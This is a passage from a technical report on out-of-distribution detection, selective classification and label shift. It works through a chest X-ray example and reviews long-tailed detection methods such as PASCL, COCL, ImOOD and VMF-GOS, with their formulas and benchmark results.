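With a separate threshold for each species, the average set contained nearly three quarters of all species. Such sets are almost useless for identification and would almost never be empty for an unfamiliar plant. The adjusted score divides each species' predicted probability by its share of the training data, which makes the sets more likely to include rare species. Ding and colleagues also tried averaging the single threshold with the separate thresholds. Giving the single threshold 1% of the weight reduced the average set size from 780 species to 7.6.

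These compromises guarantee only an overall false-alarm rate for the class proportions of the calibration data, so they lose the formal protection against label shift. Setting one threshold for each group of similar classes provides more examples per threshold, but a group's false-alarm rate can change when the proportions of the classes within it change.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) handles both rare and unseen classes. Its method tests whether a new input belongs to a class missing from the data and, if that remains plausible, adds a "joker" to the prediction set to represent any unseen class. It also uses examples of common classes mainly for calibration and those of rare classes for training, with weights to correct for the uneven split. The guarantee again holds overall, and it assumes that labelled and new inputs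 come from the same distribution, in which unseen classes keep appearing at a predictable rate. It therefore doesn't cover an outbreak or the sudden arrival of a new disease.

If the target proportions are known, the operator can keep a single threshold and reset it for the new mix. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend resampling or weighting the calibration data to match, for example using patient records from past years. For a detector, this means choosing τ so that:

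Σ_i w(y_i) · 1[S(x_i) ≥ τ] / Σ_i w(y_i) = 5%

The sums run over the held-out source inputs, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the 50/50 clinic, each pneumonia film counts as 5 films and each healthy film as 5/9. The calculation uses all the held-out films to set one threshold, so a rare class doesn't need enough examples to set its own. But false-alarm rates still differ between classes, and the hospital has to reset the threshold whenever the class proportions change.

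## How should the decision to reject an input depend on class proportions?

When pneumonia becomes more common, a chest X-ray that looks like pneumonia is less likely to show an unseen disease. An ideal detector would therefore accept such X-rays more readily during an outbreak and be stricter with those that look healthy. If unseen diseases became rarer, it would be more lenient with every X-ray.

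### The factor r(x)

A share ρ of target inputs comes from the known classes, and the rest are OOD inputs with density p_out(x). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is familiar are:

P(ID | x) / P(OOD | x) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · q(x | ID) / p_out(x)

As in the maximum likelihood method, label shift multiplies the source density of known inputs by a factor, here called r(x):

q(x | ID) = p(x | ID) · r(x), where r(x) = Σ_y w(y) p(y | x, ID)

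The factor is an average of the importance weights, weighted by the network's source probabilities. The Bayes correction divides by the same number to make the corrected probabilities sum to one, so an operator who corrects the classifier has already computed it.

In the 50/50 clinic, the weights are 5 for pneumonia and 5/9 for healthy. A film with a 90% source probability of pneumonia has r = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5/9, or about 4.6. A film that is 99% likely to be healthy has r = 0.6. At a 10% probability of pneumonia, r is exactly 1.

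Suppose 2% of films show an unseen disease, and the appearance of each of these two films is 60 times as common among films with that disease as in the source data. Before the outbreak, each film has a 55% chance of showing the unseen disease. In the 50/50 clinic, the chance falls to 21% for the film that looks like pneumonia and rises to 67% for the one that looks healthy. A detector that flags films with more than a 50% chance of being OOD should now accept the film that looks like pneumonia.

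With the energy score at T = 1, the adjustment is simple. Adding log w(y) to each logit before computing the energy gives:

−log Σ_y w(y) exp(ℓ_y) = S(x) − log r(x)

This lowers the score of the pneumonia-like film by 1.52 and raises that of the healthy-looking film by 0.51. The adjustment is right only if energy tracks the logarithm of the input density, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. For a film with a 10% probability of pneumonia, r is 1, so the shift doesn't change the odds that the film is familiar. But the Bayes correction lowers its top probability from 90% to 50%, so a maximum softmax detector that uses the corrected probabilities would score it as much less familiar.

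*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar factor, β(x), which relates a detector trained on imbalanced classes to one for balanced classes. If its scaling term γ is 1/K, β(x) equals r(x) for a target with equal classes. However, Liu and colleagues multiply the probability that an input is ID by β(x), whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by r(x). For a probability of 50% and a factor of 4.6, multiplying the probability gives 230%, while multiplying the odds gives a probability of 82%. Liu and colleagues let the network learn γ and penalise products above 1.

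### How the share of OOD inputs affects the threshold

The share of inputs that are in-distribution, ρ, multiplies the odds by the same factor for every input, so it changes the threshold but not the ranking. To make the fewest errors in total, a detector should flag an input when p_out(x)/q(x | ID) exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ). This threshold is 1 if half of all inputs are OOD, 49 if 2% are, and 999 if 0.1% are.

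If the threshold stays fixed while OOD inputs become rarer, most flags become false. The table shows 10,000 films and a detector that catches 90% of OOD films and flags 5% of known ones, which is much better than the detectors described earlier.

| OOD share | OOD films flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
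| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

In the last row, a detector that still catches 90% of out-of-distribution inputs would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09% for half its flags to be correct.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, measure precision as the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. Precision is highest when OOD inputs are rare. If 2% of inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts everything has a precision of 98%. They also note that standard benchmarks contain an unrealistically high portion of OOD inputs, sometimes more than half, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in a clinic.

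An outbreak can change ρ as well as the class proportions. Suppose the clinic normally sees 882 healthy patients, 98 with pneumonia and 20 with an unseen disease. If 784 more pneumonia patients arrive and the other numbers stay the same, the known classes reach a 50/50 mix and the OOD share falls from 2% to 1.1%. The lower OOD share multiplies every film's odds of being familiar by 1.8. Combined with r(x), this gives a total factor of 8.2 for the pneumonia-like film and 1.08 for the healthy-looking one. The detector should be stricter with healthy-looking films only if the pneumonia patients replace healthy ones, so adjusting for r(x) alone could cause needless alarms.

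### Lowest total error or equal false-alarm rates

Using the class proportions minimises total error, but it can treat the classes very unequally. An alternative is to limit the false-alarm rate of each class and catch as many OOD inputs as those limits allow. By an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, both aims lead to a rule of the same form:

flag x if p_out(x) > Σ_k λ_k p(x | k)

Minimizing total error requires λ_k = q(k) ρ/(1 − ρ), so the rule depends on the class proportions q(k) and the known share ρ. If the aim is instead to meet a limit for each class, the λ_k are constants set so that each limit is just met, and they don't depend on q(k) or ρ. Using a separate threshold for each class approximately achieves this second aim.

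Suppose the detector can use only one sign, an odd pattern that appears in 1% of healthy films, 20% of pneumonia films and 90% of films of an unseen disease. Of every 1,000 films, 50 show the unseen disease. Among the other 950, the ratio of healthy to pneumonia films is 9:1 before the outbreak and 1:1 during it.

| Rule | Before: false alarms | Before: OOD films caught | Outbreak: false alarms | Outbreak: OOD films caught |
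|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | 28 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest total cost, if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms | 28 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| At most 5% of pneumonia films flagged | 7 | 11 | 25 | 11 |

During the outbreak, flagging the pattern would catch 45 films of the new disease but cause 100 false alarms, so the rule that minimizes total error stops flagging it and misses the disease completely. The limit on flagging pneumonia films keeps the detection rate constant but low, because it lets the detector flag only a random quarter of the films with the pattern.

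Minimising total error, or total harm, makes sense when a false alarm is about equally harmful for every class and the operator has good estimates of the class proportions. A hospital whose doctors can review only a fixed number of films is in roughly this position. But the harm assigned to each kind of error must be realistic. Treating a missed disease and an unnecessary review as equally harmful gives the poor result in the first row.

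Separate false-alarm limits for each class are more suitable when a rare class is the dangerous one. If 1% of patients in the known classes have tuberculosis, a detector could flag all of them and add only one percentage point to the overall false-alarm rate. These contagious patients would wait longest if flagged X-rays go into a slow queue. If flagged X-rays go straight to a specialist, those false alarms might be welcome, and the hospital could allow a higher false-alarm rate for tuberculosis than for healthy X-rays. Separate limits also suit an operator who can't estimate the class proportions.

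Similar limits exist for classifiers that reject difficult inputs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a two-class method that limits the rejection rate of each class separately. An operator who knows the costs can instead multiply each λ_k by the cost of a false alarm in that class, to account for both danger and frequency.

### Declining uncertain predictions under label shift

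A familiar film can also be too ambiguous to classify safely. In selective classification, or abstention, a model declines inputs that it may misclassify and passes them to a person. Under Chow's rule, the classic method, if abstaining has a loss of c and a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, the model should decline an input when its highest class probability is below 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the X-ray network declines films whose probability of pneumonia lies between 20% and 80%. In the 50/50 clinic, it should apply this range to the corrected probabilities, which means declining films with uncorrected probabilities between 2.7% and 31%. A film with an uncorrected probability of 10% should now go to a doctor. The network can classify a film with an uncorrected probability of 50%, because the correction raises it to 90%.

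Chow's rule minimises the total cost of errors and abstentions, but other measures may call for declining different inputs. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, designed a method for any chosen measure:

1. Calibrate the network on held-out source data.
2. Estimate the new class proportions by EM and apply the Bayes correction.
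3. Use the corrected probabilities in place of the unknown labels to estimate how much the measure would improve if the model declined a given set of inputs.
4. Decline the set with the largest estimated gain, up to a fixed share of all inputs.

One of the measures is sensitivity (recall for the positive class) at a fixed specificity (recall for the negative class). For this measure, the method sorts the inputs by probability and considers declining each block of neighbouring inputs. It draws random labels from the probabilities 100 times and picks the block whose removal gives the highest average sensitivity.

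Shrikumar and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on photographs of cats and dogs. The training data had equal numbers of each class, while the test data had twice as many negatives as positives. The table gives sensitivity at 99% specificity when each method rejected 30% of the inputs, with and without correction for label shift.

| Method | Reviews, uncorrected | Reviews, corrected | Photographs, uncorrected | Photographs, corrected |
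|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 35.7% | 35.7% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Decline the least confident | 44.3% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 52.3% |
| Confidence threshold for each predicted class | 69.8% | 58.7% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Largest estimated gain | 62.3% | 70.7% | 56.2% | 61.4% |

With two classes, the correction doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the first row stays the same. The correction helps only by changing which inputs the model rejects. The class thresholds were tuned on the uncorrected validation data, and correcting the probabilities without resetting those thresholds lowered sensitivity by 9 to 11 points. When the methods rejected only 15% of inputs, the same correction raised sensitivity by 4 to 5 points, so a threshold tuned on one class mix has an unpredictable effect on another.

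A third test used photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. Shrikumar and colleagues made the diseased grades up to eight times as common relative to healthy eyes. They measured weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true grades and about 0 for chance agreement. Correcting the probabilities raised kappa from 0.732 to 0.782 without declining any images. Declining the least confident 30% without the correction gave 0.779. Correcting and then declining the 30% with the largest estimated gain gave 0.856.

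Without label shift, rejecting the least confident 30% of images lowered kappa from 0.810 to 0.752. Many of the rejected images were probably of diseased eyes, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all the remaining images have the same grade.

All these shifts were artificial, and the test data contained no OOD inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest removing OOD inputs before applying their method, but this can change the class proportions. A detector that flags 3% of healthy films and 23% of pneumonia films would turn a 50/50 mix into one with 44% pneumonia. It would also remove the most unusual films of each class. The hospital should therefore filter its source films with the same detector before calibrating the network and estimating proportions.

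### Abstention and rare classes

A rejection rule that minimizes total error can treat classes unequally. In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) divided the classes of long-tailed image datasets into a head group and a tail group, with at most 20 training images for each tail class. Chow's rule gave the lowest total error, but on ImageNet its error was substantially higher on accepted tail images than on accepted head images.

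They derived the best rule for balanced error, which is the average of the two groups' error rates among accepted inputs. The model predicts the class with the highest p(y | x)/α_y and declines the input if:

max_y p(y | x)/α_y < Σ_y (1/α_y − μ_y) p(y | x) − c

Here α_y is proportional to the share of all inputs that are in y's group and accepted by the model. The constants μ_y adjust how often the model accepts inputs from each group. Rejecting inputs changes α, which changes the rule, so the algorithm applies the rule, recounts the accepted inputs and repeats. It chooses μ using validation data.

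Narasimhan and colleagues compared methods by the area under the curve of balanced error against the share of inputs declined. On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the area from 0.51 for Chow's rule to 0.29. On ImageNet it fell from 0.41 to 0.21, and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, from 0.13 to 0.11. Training the network with a balanced loss and then using Chow's rule gave areas of 0.36, 0.21 and 0.11 on the same three datasets. Balanced training achieved most of the improvement on the two larger datasets, but the new rule needs no retraining.

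The training and test data had the same class proportions, so the experiments didn't test label shift. If the rejection rule stays fixed and the mix within each group doesn't change, label shift doesn't change each group's error rate among accepted inputs. It can still change how many inputs the model rejects, and so how much work is left for doctors.

### Rejecting likely errors and OOD inputs together

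A user usually needs protection from both wrong diagnoses and unseen diseases. Franc and colleagues derive the best combined rule. If c is the cost of rejecting a known input and C is the extra cost of classifying an OOD input instead of rejecting it, the model should reject x when:

[1 − max_y q(y | x)] + C · (1 − ρ)/ρ · p_out(x)/q(x | ID) > c

The first term is the chance of misclassifying the input if it is familiar, and the second reflects how likely it is to be OOD. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. Setting C to zero gives Chow's rule, and dropping the first term gives the ideal OOD detector.

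Label shift changes both terms, because the Bayes correction changes the class probabilities and r(x) changes the density of known inputs. The table applies the rule to two X-rays, with c = 0.2, C = 1 and an OOD share of 2%. Each X-ray's appearance is six times as common among X-rays of the unseen disease as in the source data.

| Film, by source probability | Score before the outbreak | Decision | Score in the 50/50 clinic | Decision |
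|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% pneumonia | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 | Reject | 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 | Accept |
| 99% healthy | 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13 | Accept | 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.29 | Reject |

The outbreak reverses both decisions, although the films and the network are the same.

If ρ is unknown, Franc and colleagues suggest minimising the error among accepted ID inputs while accepting at least a fixed share of ID inputs and at most a fixed share of OOD inputs. The best score is still a weighted sum of the two terms, but the weight comes from validation data. This avoids estimating ρ but requires examples of OOD inputs, and the share of ID inputs accepted still depends on the class proportions.

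In a simulation with three known classes, the model had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The ideal OOD detector met these limits with an error rate of 15.7% among accepted ID inputs, while the best weighted sum met them with an error rate of 13.3%. Chow's rule could not meet the limits. The ideal detector had the highest AUROC, so AUROC alone would not have revealed its higher error rate.

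On real images the gain was much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, a k-nearest-neighbour detector had an error rate of 0.665% among accepted images, and adding maximum softmax lowered it to 0.652%, a difference of about one image in 7,700. The measure also selects the weight on the same labelled images it uses to count errors, so a combination can't do worse than either of its parts.

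Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) explain why maximum softmax probability can't identify both likely misclassifications and inputs from unseen classes. Suppose a chest X-ray has a 95% chance of showing an unseen disease, a 4.5% chance of being healthy and a 0.5% chance of showing pneumonia. A network trained only on the last two classes divides their probabilities by their total of 5% and gives a 90% probability of healthy. This output no longer reflects the 95% chance of an unseen disease, which is the information needed to detect the input as out-of-distribution.

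The combined rule's success depends heavily on its estimate of p_out(x)/q(x | ID). Narasimhan and colleagues built two versions of the rule, each using a different existing OOD score, and compared them with maximum softmax and with SIRC, a method from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) that multiplies functions of two scores instead of adding them. On ImageNet, one version did better than the alternatives on five of eight OOD datasets, but the other did worse than maximum softmax on all eight.

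Half of the inputs in these tests were OOD. If the network misclassifies 6.5% of known films, 1,000 films in such a test would include 500 OOD films and about 33 misclassified known ones. In a clinic where 2% of films are OOD, 1,000 films would include 20 OOD films and about 64 misclassified known ones. A method that ranks first in the test because it detects OOD inputs well may therefore be the wrong choice for the clinic. The 2022 paper that introduced SIRC also notes that the proportion of OOD inputs depends on where the model is used.

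Abstention methods without an OOD score sometimes reject unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 16 methods. In tests on MNIST and SVHN, 11 of them accepted fewer than 1% of OOD images when set to accept 70% of ordinary images, but none rejected every OOD image when set to accept 99%. These methods are designed to reject inputs near the boundary between known classes, and an unfamiliar input can lie far from that boundary. More recent work, such as *Know When to Abstain* (2025), has improved abstention with likelihood ratios but focuses on covariate shift.

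Another approach is to give the network an extra output for OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained a language model to label texts as negative, positive or OOD, using synthetic OOD examples. On mixed data, the model made fewer errors than standard OOD scores. With such a network, a change in ρ is label shift with one more class, so the Bayes correction can adjust for ρ and the class proportions together. This works only if the OOD examples in training resemble those in deployment, because label shift requires p(x | y) to stay the same for the OOD class too.

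## What goes wrong when a detector is trained on imbalanced classes?

An OOD detector trained on imbalanced classes tends to flag many inputs from rare known classes and to accept OOD inputs that the network assigns to common ones. Suppose a film of an unseen disease has features that are equally likely in healthy people and pneumonia patients. The X-ray network then outputs the training proportions, a 90% probability of healthy. A pneumonia film whose features are nine times as likely under pneumonia gets a 50% probability for each class. Maximum softmax therefore rates the pneumonia film as more likely to be OOD than the film of the unseen disease.

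### Long-tailed training and balanced tests

Researchers usually study these errors on long-tailed versions of standard image datasets, made by discarding most of the images in some classes. The table lists the sizes of these versions, taken from *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), and the importance weights derived from those sizes.

| Dataset | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Importance weights of those classes |
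|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 12,406 | 5,000 and 50 | 0.25 and 25 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 0.22 and 22 |
| ImageNet-LT | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 0.09 and 23 |

The test sets contain equal numbers of images from each class, taken from the same collections as the training images. Moving from training to testing is therefore a severe label shift. By comparison, the weight of pneumonia in the 50/50 clinic was only 5.

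Long-tailed training also gives the network too few examples of rare classes, which reweighting can't fix. A network trained on only 50 photographs of trucks learns poorly what trucks look like, so its estimate of p(x | y) is bad as well as its estimate of p(y). Results on these benchmarks don't separate the effects of the two errors.

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained two ResNet-18s for each of six detectors, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR10-LT. They tested the detectors on six OOD datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. Most of the detectors used outlier exposure, which adds outlier images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The table shows four of the six detectors. "False alarms" is the share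 of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Wang and colleagues call this FPR95, but this report defines FPR95 the other way round.

| Detector | AUROC, balanced training | AUROC, long-tailed | False alarms, balanced | False alarms, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.859 | 0.723 | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 | 0.899 | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| Energy with outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.893 | 14.8% | 40.9% |
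| One extra class for outliers (NTOM) | 0.969 | 0.929 | 15.0% | 29.0% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, four times as many as CIFAR10-LT, so part of the drop may come from having less data. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) controlled for this in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* by comparing balanced and imbalanced ImageNet subsets of the same size. All four detectors they compared still performed worse when the classes were imbalanced.

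### Two opposite errors

Miao, Pang and colleagues measured detection separately for head and tail classes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023). With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, AUROC for distinguishing in-distribution images from OOD images was 0.960 for head classes but 0.826 for tail classes. FPR95 was 20.6% for head classes and 72.1% for tail classes.

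The problem is visible because the test set is balanced. The three largest classes of CIFAR10-LT hold 79% of the training images and the three smallest hold 2%, but each group makes up 30% of the test set. If those groups are the head and the tail, the detector's overall AUROC of 0.898 would rise to about 0.95 on test images with the same class proportions as the training set, and a developer who tested it that way might see little wrong with it.

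The other error is accepting OOD images as ID. When Liu and colleagues counted the mistakes of three detectors on CIFAR10-LT, most of the wrongly accepted OOD images were ones that the network had labelled as head classes, and most of the wrongly flagged ID images came from tail classes. Miao and colleagues likewise found that a network trained on long-tailed data often assigned OOD images to head classes with high confidence.

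### PASCL: separating rare classes from outliers

Wang and colleagues concentrated on the first error. Their method, partial and asymmetric supervised contrastive learning (PASCL), trains the network to place tail-class images far from outliers in its feature space. The full training loss is:

L = L_in + λ_1 L_out + λ_2 L_c

L_in is the cross-entropy loss on known images and L_out is the outlier-exposure loss. The new term, L_c, is an average over tail-class images x of:

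L_c(x) = −(1/|P(x)|) Σ_{p∈P(x)} log [exp(z(x)·z(p)/T) / Σ_{a∈A(x)} exp(z(x)·z(a)/T)]

Here z(x) is the network's feature vector for x, P(x) contains the other images of the same class, and A(x) contains all the other tail-class images and the outliers. The loss falls when x moves closer to its own class and further from everything else in A(x). The loss leaves out head classes because the network already separates them fairly well. Outliers needn't have anything in common, so they appear only in the denominator and the loss doesn't pull them together.

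A second stage then fits a separate final layer and normalisation settings for classification, using only known images. PASCL uses this second branch to classify images and the first to detect OOD inputs.

Compared with outlier exposure, PASCL raised AUROC from 0.898 to 0.910 on CIFAR10-LT, from 0.729 to 0.733 on CIFAR100-LT and from 0.663 to 0.680 on ImageNet-LT. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, the false alarm rate fell by 1.3, 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points. These gains are small, and on CIFAR100-LT the change in AUROC was smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Classification accuracy improved more, by 3.2, 4.1 and 7.9 percentage points.

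Wang and colleagues also tried adding three standard methods for long-tailed classification to outlier exposure. On CIFAR10-LT, each slightly lowered AUROC. Making a network better at recognising rare classes doesn't necessarily help it distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs.

### COCL: an extra class for outliers

Miao and colleagues argue that the equal probabilities used in outlier exposure are a poor target for long-tailed data, and instead give the network an extra output, class K + 1, for outliers. The probability of this class is the OOD score. Their method, calibrated outlier class learning (COCL), adds two terms to the loss:

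L = L_in + λ_1 L_{K+1} + λ_2 L_t + λ_3 L_h

L_{K+1} is the cross-entropy loss for labelling outliers as class K + 1. L_t pulls each tail-class image towards a learned reference point for its class and away from outliers and the other reference points. L_h deals with head classes. For each outlier x, it is:

L_h(x) = max(0, ‖z(x) − z(x⁺)‖² − ‖z(x) − z(x⁻)‖² + m)

In this formula, x⁺ is the outlier furthest from x in the current batch, x⁻ is a random head-class image and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the head-class image is at least m further from x than the furthest outlier is.

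COCL also calibrates the outputs after training. It subtracts c · log p(y) from the logit of each known class, where c is an adjustable constant, and leaves the logit of the outlier class unchanged. With c = 1 on CIFAR10-LT, this adds 0.9 to the logit of the largest class, aeroplanes, and 5.5 to the logit of the smallest, trucks.

This step is the Bayes correction for equal class proportions. With c = 1, it multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by Σ_y p(y | x, ID)/p(y), which equals K · r(x) for a balanced target. The constant K only changes the threshold, so multiplying by the exact factor r(x) would rank inputs in the same order.

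Miao and colleagues tested the parts separately, which roughly shows how much of the damage comes from the wrong class proportions. The table shows AUROC.

| Training and calibration | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class only | 0.899 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| With L_t and L_h | 0.917 | 0.761 | 0.708 |
| With calibration | 0.921 | 0.755 | 0.704 |
| With all three | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.719 |

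Calibration alone achieved between 42% and 64% of the full gain. It also raised accuracy on the tail classes of CIFAR10-LT from 56.5% to 76.6%, whereas the two extra losses raised it only to 57.3%. A good part of the problem is therefore ordinary label shift, which an operator can correct without retraining, at least when the network has an output for outliers.

The next table compares the methods under the definition of FPR95 used here. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, as reported by Miao and colleagues.

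| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.898, 53.2% | 0.735, 86.3% | 0.683, 91.0% |
| PASCL | 0.910, 42.9% | 0.733, 79.4% | 0.680, 82.3% |
| Outlier class only | 0.899, 41.1% | 0.736, 81.9% | 0.687, 77.5% |
| COCL | 0.933, 30.9% | 0.783, 74.1% | 0.719, 75.6% |

In these results, PASCL's small advantage in AUROC over outlier exposure disappears on the two harder datasets, though PASCL still has a lower FPR95. Even COCL accepts three quarters of OOD images on those datasets. COCL also doesn't help when unseen classes closely resemble known ones. When CIFAR-10 images were the OOD inputs for CIFAR100-LT, its AUROC was 0.621, compared with 0.626 for outlier exposure.

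*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses several outlier classes instead of one, and pastes tail-class images onto OOD backgrounds so that the network learns to rely on the object itself. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, EAT's AUROC was slightly lower than COCL's on CIFAR10-LT (0.929 for EAT) and clearly lower on CIFAR100-LT (0.755 for EAT).

### ImOOD: correcting the bias during training

Liu and colleagues build a correction for class proportions into the training loss. Their method, ImOOD, gives the network an output g(x) for detection alongside its class outputs. The sigmoid function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns this into a probability that the input is in-distribution. The bias term β(x), mentioned earlier, converts it to the probability under balanced classes:

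P_bal(ID | x) = β(x) · P(ID | x), where β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) p(y | x, ID) / p(y)

Dividing by p(y) makes β large for inputs that look like a tail class and small for inputs that look like a head class, so the correction addresses both errors.

The training loss for detection is the binary cross-entropy (BCE):

L_ood = BCE(g(x) − Δ(x), t), where Δ(x) = log[(β(x) − 1)e^{g(x)} + β(x)]

The label t is 1 for known images and 0 for outliers. For a known tail-class image, Δ is positive, so the network has to produce a higher g to fit the label. For an outlier that looks like a head class, Δ is negative, so g has to be lower. After training, the detector uses g alone and doesn't need to compute β.

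Since label shift multiplies the odds by r(x), the exact adjustment would be Δ(x) = log r(x). The two versions nearly agree when the input is probably OOD, because small odds and small probabilities are almost equal, but they differ for familiar inputs. Suppose the hospital uses ImOOD to adapt its detector to the 50/50 clinic, with γ fixed at 1/2. For a film that is certainly healthy if it is familiar, β is 0.56, so the corrected probability that it is familiar cannot exceed 56%. If the detector started at 99%, the exact correction would give 98.2%. The logarithm in Δ is also undefined for such a film once σ(g) exceeds 56%.

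The discrepancy comes from a step in the proof. Liu and colleagues assume that balancing the classes leaves p(x), the overall distribution of inputs, unchanged. Under label shift it does change, because images of the former tail classes become more common. Writing P for P(ID | x) and keeping the share of OOD inputs fixed, the value of γ that makes β exact is:

γ(x) = (1/K) / (1 − P + P · r(x))

For a CIFAR10-LT image with P = 99%, this gives Kγ ≈ 3.9 if the image is clearly an aeroplane and 0.04 if it is clearly a truck. β is close to 1 in both cases, as it should be, because an input that is almost certainly familiar remains so under any class mix.

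ImOOD learns γ instead of calculating it, and the learned values were indeed higher for head classes than for tail classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network overestimating p(x | y) for tail classes because it has seen so few examples of them. The missing change in p(x) would also explain this pattern, as would the training procedure, which updates γ only through a penalty on values of β(x)σ(g(x)) above 1. Such values occur mostly for tail-like inputs, so the penalty lowers γ for those inputs, but nothing in the procedure raises γ to its correct value for head-like inputs.

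An experiment on CIFAR10-LT suggests that γ compensates for an important error. Without correction, AUROC was 0.901. Fixing γ at 1/K lowered it slightly to 0.898, learning one value per class raised it to 0.920, and letting γ depend on the image raised it to 0.922. Liu and colleagues didn't test log r(x), which would need no learned γ. COCL's calibration multiplies the odds, and its results suggest that the simpler correction could work.

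Adding ImOOD to PASCL raised AUROC from 0.910 to 0.929 on CIFAR10-LT, from 0.733 to 0.742 on CIFAR100-LT and from 0.680 to 0.747 on ImageNet-LT. Adding it to COCL gave much smaller gains on the two CIFAR datasets, from 0.933 to 0.936 and from 0.783 to 0.785, perhaps because COCL already corrects for class proportions. On ImageNet-LT, adding it to COCL raised AUROC from 0.739 to 0.758, with the lower figure taken from Liu and colleagues' own run of COCL.

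The FPR95 figures are harder to compare because Liu and colleagues' table mixes both definitions. On CIFAR10-LT, it takes PASCL's 33.4% from Wang and colleagues and COCL's 30.9% from Miao and colleagues. Miao and colleagues report 42.9% for PASCL, so the gap between the two methods is 12 points by their definition, not the 2.5 points in the table. ImOOD reports reducing PASCL's figure on that dataset from 33.4% to 28.7%. This figure appears to be the rate of false alarms at 95% detection, because ImOOD's figure for outlier exposure closely matches that of Wang and colleagues.

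### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly changes how the network learns from outliers or where the outliers come from. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, found that training on randomly chosen outliers helps the network little, because many resemble no known class. Their method, RSCL, ranks candidate outliers by the probability the network assigns to tail classes, sorts them into three equal groups (tail-like, head-like and neutral), and trains on outliers from all three.

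RSCL also replaces the fixed temperature in the contrastive losses with one for each class:

T_y = T · [1 − √(e/E) · √n̂_y]

In this formula, e is the current training epoch, E is the total number of epochs and n̂_y is the class size after scaling the vector of class sizes to length 1. A lower temperature amplifies differences in similarity. Feng and colleagues intend the formula to make tail classes more compact and to push outliers away from head classes. By the end of training on CIFAR100-LT, however, it lowers the temperature by about 55% for the largest class and only about 5% for the smallest, so it acts mainly on head classes. Feng and colleagues report better detection and accuracy than earlier methods.

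A hospital may have no suitable collection of outlier images, or may be unable to share one for privacy reasons. DARL, a 2025 method, instead mixes known images to make artificial outliers. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VMF-GOS* that such mixtures look too much like tail-class images, which blurs the boundary the detector is supposed to learn. Their method creates outliers in the network's feature space instead.

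VMF-GOS scales each feature vector to length 1, so that all images lie on a sphere, and describes each class by its average direction μ and a concentration κ. If t is the cosine of the angle between an image and μ, then 2κ(1 − t) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features. The method creates outliers in three steps:

1. It draws a value ξ between two and three standard deviations above the mean of that distribution.
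2. It converts the value to a cosine, t = 1 − ξ/(2κ).
3. It places the outlier at that angle from μ, in a random direction.

With 128 features and κ = 500, for example, typical images of a class lie about 29° from its centre, and the artificial outliers form a ring just outside the class, between 33° and 34° from the centre. Every class gets the same number of outliers, however few real images it has. The training loss separates real images from these outliers in both their features and their energies. It also adds log p(y) to the logits to remove the bias towards head classes.

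Peng and colleagues report that, on the long-tailed CIFAR benchmarks, VMF-GOS outperforms methods that train on real outlier images. It may be weak on the rarest classes. The smallest class in CIFAR100-LT has five images, too few to estimate a direction and a concentration in many dimensions. Five images tend to lie closer to their own average than new images do, so the estimated ring could be too tight and overlap with real members of the class.

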